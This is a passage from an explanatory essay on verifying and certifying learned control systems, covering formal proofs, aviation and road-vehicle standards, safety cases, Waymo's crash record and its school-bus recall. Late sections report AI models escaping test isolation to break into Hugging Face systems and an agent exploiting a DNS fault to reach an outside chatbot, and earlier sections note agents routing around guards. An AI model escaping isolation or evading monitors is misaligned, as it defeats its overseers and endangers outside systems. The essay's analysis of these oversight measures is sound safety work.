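A *shield* applies the same idea to systems with a limited number of states. Before use, software works out which states make an accident unavoidable, and during use the shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with discrete states.

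A third design keeps a simple backup controller ready and switches to it while the backup can still bring the system to safety. Hard braking is an obvious backup for a car, though it may cause a collision from behind. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to keep flying and avoid everything around it. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance backup of this kind, whether a person or software is flying the aircraft. In the prototype's second counterexample, it intervened unnecessarily and caused a collision.

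For more complicated machines, it may be impossible to write a barrier function by hand. Developers can train a network to act as one, but they then have to verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 learned safety functions for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six valid and found counterexamples to the other six. An unverified learned safety function may therefore be no safer than the policy it controls.

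Language-model agents also have guards, which check each proposed action against a set of rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that one guard cut unsafe actions by 65% in a study of household agents. In another study, of agents that handle customers' transactions, guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the same result. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings, including this one, as low or very low. This finding may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason to count completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

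### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof starts from a written requirement, which, like a reward or a failure criterion, can miss what its authors wanted. For example, a correct proof that a car never collides would not show that it waits on the slip road. Translating ordinary language into formal requirements is also error-prone. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation can give false confidence because the proof contains no error.

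A safety proof also depends on an accurate model of the world, and small changes to that model can reverse the result for the same network. Sasaki and colleagues describe a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, tools proved that the system keeps a safe distance if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the system fails if the pilot chooses the worst one. In another problem, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its output 20 times a second, while a fourth, which assumed that the same controller's output changes continuously, found a violation.

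Rounding can also invalidate a safety proof. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but the deployed network rounds them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0. Subtracting first gives the exact answer, 1. A policy that brakes when this total exceeds 0.5 would brake under exact arithmetic but might not brake on the road.

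Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly. Tools still earn points for a counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor.

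The verification tools contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect, and one of alpha-beta-CROWN's. Some errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that test set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may not expose false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that separate software can check, as some already do.

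When a policy works from camera images, it is harder to decide which inputs the proof should cover. A set that lets each pixel vary slightly contains mostly noise patterns that no camera would record, and leaves out fog, glare and an overturned trailer. One solution is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have a second network generate the image from them. Researchers did this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined system has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that change the surroundings. Most of the tools tested on the 60 problems for this system solved them all. But the proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, so their usefulness depends on how well it represents a real taxiway.

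Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. One set of problems in the competition represents each sentence by 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of it. A network has to classify every point in the box the same way. Tools found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The network has about 4,000 parameters and only sorts sentences into two classes. An agent that writes its own plans and reads whatever its tools return has far more possible inputs than this network, and each of its actions also depends on everything it has read.

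Marzari and colleagues consider verifying policies that remember past experience one of the main open problems. A verification tool must work out which memories that experience could have produced. If it includes impossible ones, it may report failures that can never happen. With several agents, each has its own memory and partial view of the situation. For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues found no method that gives reliable guarantees for whole tasks, works at a realistic scale and still lets the agent do its job.

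## What regulators and developers require before release

To find failures, regulators usually ask a developer for a combination of tests, analysis, independent review and monitoring in use, then decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Most of their rules date from a time when engineers wrote every instruction a machine followed. Regulators have adapted these rules fairly well to brittleness, but much less to specification gaming or to policies that can detect when they are being tested.

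### Aviation software and trained networks

DO-178C, the main software standard for airliners, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. If code has no requirement behind it, either the code is unnecessary or someone forgot to write the requirement down. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

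Passing a code coverage check shows nothing about how a trained network behaves. The code of a ReLU network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a single input usually runs every line and takes both branches. The network's behaviour depends on its weights. Each network in the ACAS Xu prototype has about 13,000 of them, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn if an intruder is directly ahead".

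The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance, and it shifts much of the work of tracing requirements from the code to the data. Under its 2024 guidance, a developer defines the network's operating domain, shows that the training and test data cover it, estimates performance on unseen data and checks that small input changes do not cause large output changes. The guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them, but not yet reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules based on this approach.

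The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have developed a process standard with similar aims, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards.

Checks like these should find a good deal of brittleness, such as a network's poor performance on images from a type of camera not represented in its training data. They are less likely to find a flawed objective, because a network can match its labels perfectly even when the labels are wrong. They also largely exclude reinforcement learning, where reward hacking arises.

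### How ACAS X gained acceptance

Regulators have accepted a policy that nobody wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, follows a large set of hand-written rules, and even a small change to them can have effects that are hard to predict. ACAS X looks up a score for each possible advisory in a table and picks the best one.

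An algorithm calculates the table by working backwards from collisions. Its written objective includes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. Engineers had to choose those weights, so the objective could have favoured the wrong behaviour, such as alerting pilots constantly to avoid a few more collisions. The validation of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, included several checks on this:

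1. Researchers built a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, using nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.
2. They generated large numbers of encounters from the model and counted near misses, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also counted unnecessary alerts, reversals and other advisories that pilots would find disruptive.
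3. They searched for failures by making encounters more extreme and by adaptive stress testing, which had one of its first uses here.
4. They adjusted the logic and repeated the simulations, in a process that took 15 months.
5. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in real aircraft.
6. Aircraft flew with the system across the United States for nine months of ordinary operations.

The scripted flights could not establish a collision rate. Even with no failures, 279 runs would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%, and the crews had to keep a safe separation throughout. The flights were mainly useful for checking the simulator against reality and finding problems to fix. The nine months of ordinary flying then led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft, although the system had already been through extensive simulation.

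The usual summary of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near miss with the system divided by the probability without it. By earlier estimates, TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, a ratio of roughly 0.125. The ratio does not show how many near misses the system causes. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near miss without a system. A system that fails to prevent 125 of them and causes none has a ratio of 0.125. A system that fails to prevent 75 and causes 50 new ones has the same ratio, but pilots would have good reason to distrust it.

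Acceptance also involved people outside the design team. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, operators, pilots and controllers reviewed the results, and other groups often ran their own evaluations. The resulting standard includes the decision logic, written in a programming language. Regulators then approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft, and set procedures for pilots and controllers. One procedure requires pilots to follow the system's advisories when they conflict with a controller's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

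Monitoring continues after release. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts that advisory automatically, and researchers and regulators collect these messages to look for faults. Records from TCAS helped the designers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

This process is well suited to finding brittleness within the airspace the model describes, and the separate alert counts and the pilots' reactions would probably expose a badly weighted objective. The lookup table has almost no way to distinguish a test from real flight, because it receives only a few numbers about the two aircraft and gives the same answer whenever those numbers and the online adjustments are the same. A language-model agent receives far more information about its surroundings.

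Validating one component can leave other risks unaddressed. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues think the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X. They also expect neural networks to require new certification processes. Regulators accepted ACAS X as an optimised table, so its approval is not a precedent for the compressed neural networks that could steer aircraft into collisions.

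### Rules for automated road vehicles

Car makers have long had a standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, but a learned policy can cause a crash when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should use analysis and testing to find unknown hazards, then reduce the risk by redesigning the system or narrowing its operating domain. For example, an overturned trailer that a car fails to detect is an unknown hazard until a test or a crash reveals it.

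ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including how to specify, collect and check training data. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a full safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case should address. It doesn't set a maximum number of crashes per mile. The developer has to justify its own criteria, have someone independent assess the case, and track whether the case's assumptions still hold on the road.

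The new UN rules on automated driving require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests and reporting after release. Reporting is the most likely of these to catch a policy that behaves differently in tests, because it adds evidence of how the policy behaves in ordinary traffic. It works only if someone records the right events, not just crashes.

United States federal law has traditionally relied less on approving vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. States can also require permits.

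Engineers applying such standards still have to decide how much testing is enough. In Song and colleagues' survey of the carmaker's staff, how to argue that testing is complete scored 3.4 out of 5 for automated driving in general, but 4.4 for systems in which one network handles everything from sensors to driving. How to reuse safety evidence after frequent retraining and software updates scored 3.8. Only five people gave ratings, but the higher score for single-network systems is what one would expect, because such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector that a developer could test against its own requirement.

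### Medical devices and weapons

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer that retrains its software afterwards may need to submit a new application. Under guidance completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. Changes within an authorised plan need no new application. This suits a brittle image classifier that needs retraining for a new type of scanner. The plan gives less protection if its tests rely on a misleading measure, and an estimate of a treatment policy's benefit based on old hospital records can be misleading. A prospective trial that compares patients treated with and without the policy's advice provides much stronger evidence.

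The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, and for senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. Testing against adaptive opponents is the right way to look for blind spots like KataGo's, but the results depend heavily on how much time and access the test team has.

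### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they are common in nuclear power, aviation and automated driving. It argues that they can help developers decide whether to release a system and help regulators judge whether it meets their requirements.

The case begins with a claim, such as "within its operating domain, this car will hit stopped vehicles less often than a competent human driver does". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Each of these needs evidence, and a good case also states what would overturn it. Safety engineers call such conditions *defeaters*. A simplified case for the car that approaches a stopped vehicle, fitted with the runtime guard described earlier, might contain these parts:

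| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard brakes in time if its measurements are right | A proof based on the gap, the speed and the available braking | Less grip than the proof assumes |
| The car detects stopped vehicles early enough | Road tests and a directed search for missed vehicles | A missed trailer, or a pattern that hides a vehicle |
| The car stays within its operating domain | Records of weather, roads and speeds | Driving on ice |
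| The released software is the software that was tested | Version records and a comparison of old and new behaviour | An update without a new assessment |

The table makes it easier to see what each piece of evidence covers. For example, the proof in the first row would still be valid if the car failed to detect a trailer and hit it. A critic can also challenge one step without disputing the whole case.

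A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to look for support rather than for reasons to doubt it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. Although the document was long and had gone through a formal process, it ended up confirming what its writers already believed.

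### A driving company's case and OpenAI's

In 2023 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published an account of how it builds a safety case. The top-level claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. The case considers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates, and includes a separate assessment of how credible the argument and evidence are. Waymo can specify cities, roads and weather, simulate driving in those conditions, and compare its record with that of human drivers.

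OpenAI began describing a similar requirement for its most capable models in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

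OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the safeguards the company relies on at each stage. The table follows a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | The model's own alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
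| Public release | Outside people and organisations use it | The model's own alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

An OpenAI model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release. The safety case has to begin before there is a product to release because a model with access to computers can cause harm during its own tests, whereas a car mainly endangers others when it drives on a road. In July 2026, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

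A later incident tested the claim that monitoring would catch an escape. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

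OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The more relevant change is that monitoring now automatically stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A defeater should work this way. When an event contradicts part of the case, the developer should stop and repair that part before relying on it again.

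OpenAI's safeguards address deception more directly than the road standards do. It tests whether a model evades restrictions, replays records of real programming work, which may be harder to recognise as a test, and evaluates how easy the model is to monitor. These tests may also reveal specification gaming, but mainly the forms that testers know to look for. OpenAI says that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so its safety argument at that stage relies heavily on isolation. Once staff use the model with internal messages, source code and the internet, the argument depends more on alignment, which is the hardest quality to measure.

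It also has no measure comparable to crashes per mile. A count of harmful actions per million tasks would depend on which tasks the model was given, what tools it could use and how many harmful actions the monitors missed. There is no obvious human benchmark for thousands of agents working together on a research problem, either.

Outside review could make up for some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Assessors who can examine only the evidence a company selects may find errors in its argument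 but can easily miss evidence elsewhere that would undermine it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a human driver to compare their rates of some kinds of crash with those of human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than expected for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo publishes updated comparisons on its website.

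A fair comparison is difficult because Waymo has to report many minor crashes that a human driver would never mention to the police. Comparing the raw figures would make its cars look worse than they are. Kusano and colleagues therefore focused on more serious outcomes and adjusted the human figures for injuries missing from police records. They also matched the human benchmark to the areas and types of road where Waymo operated. They counted crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame.

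A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than a human baseline. Claims depend partly on fault and come from separate records, so the crash result is less likely to come from a quirk of police reporting. However, Waymo employees helped write both papers, and Waymo decides where and when its cars operate.

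Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the development of UL 4600, has argued that Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence. The benchmark averages over all human drivers, including drunk ones, while the UN rules refer to a competent driver. Waymo's miles also come from several versions of its software.

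Even with these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places studied, because the reductions are large and two different measures show them. The record is much weaker evidence about rare situations and about behaviour that breaks a rule without usually causing a crash.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

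Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). A software recall usually means an update, and Waymo said it had already installed this one on every affected vehicle by 17 November. Waymo's filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

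On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of Waymo's vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, it is not a finding that the fix failed. The cause is still unknown and could be a learned network, a hand-written rule, their interaction or something else, so the case cannot yet count as an example of a brittle learned policy.

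The update could have worked even if most of the violations came after it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed one in 100 stopped buses before the update and met 2,000 of them, for 20 violations. If the update halved the rate but the cars then met 10,000 buses, they would commit 50 more violations, and about 70% of the total would come after the update. Closer attention from schools could also raise the number of reports. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed.

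Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is consistent with the problem having largely stopped after later changes. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a full count of encounters from the cars' own records.

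Besides its recall over school buses, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several reports of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Recalls can correct failures that earlier tests missed, but other road users face the risk until the cars are fixed.

### Measured outcomes or evidence about the design

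People who would approve a system on measured outcomes argue that design evidence is only a way to predict harm, and that counting harm directly is better when possible. Delaying release can also do harm. In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves modelled the introduction of automated cars over several decades. In most of their scenarios, releasing cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

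Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a better average safety record is not enough. Suppose human drivers injure 100 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, while automated cars injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Injuries fall by about 42% overall, but injuries to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, rise by 50%. Waymo's published results do not show such a shift, since its rate of pedestrian injuries also fell, but an overall average could hide one elsewhere. Koopman and Widen also object to excusing an automated car's negligent driving in one case because it drove well in others.

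There is also disagreement about how well past outcomes predict future ones. Past outcomes are a good guide when the software and operating domain change slowly and harm is common enough to measure, but a poor one for a newly trained model with new abilities or a failure so serious that one occurrence is too many. In aviation, the approach for ACAS X was to require design evidence before release and keep measuring outcomes afterwards.

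The school-bus case partly supports each side. Waymo's low injury rate did not show that its cars were passing stopped buses, which is a reason to ask for evidence about specific behaviour before release. But Waymo also had a published safety-case method, a formal recall and a fix it considered complete. NHTSA had reason to doubt the fix because schools and others kept reporting what the cars did on the road.
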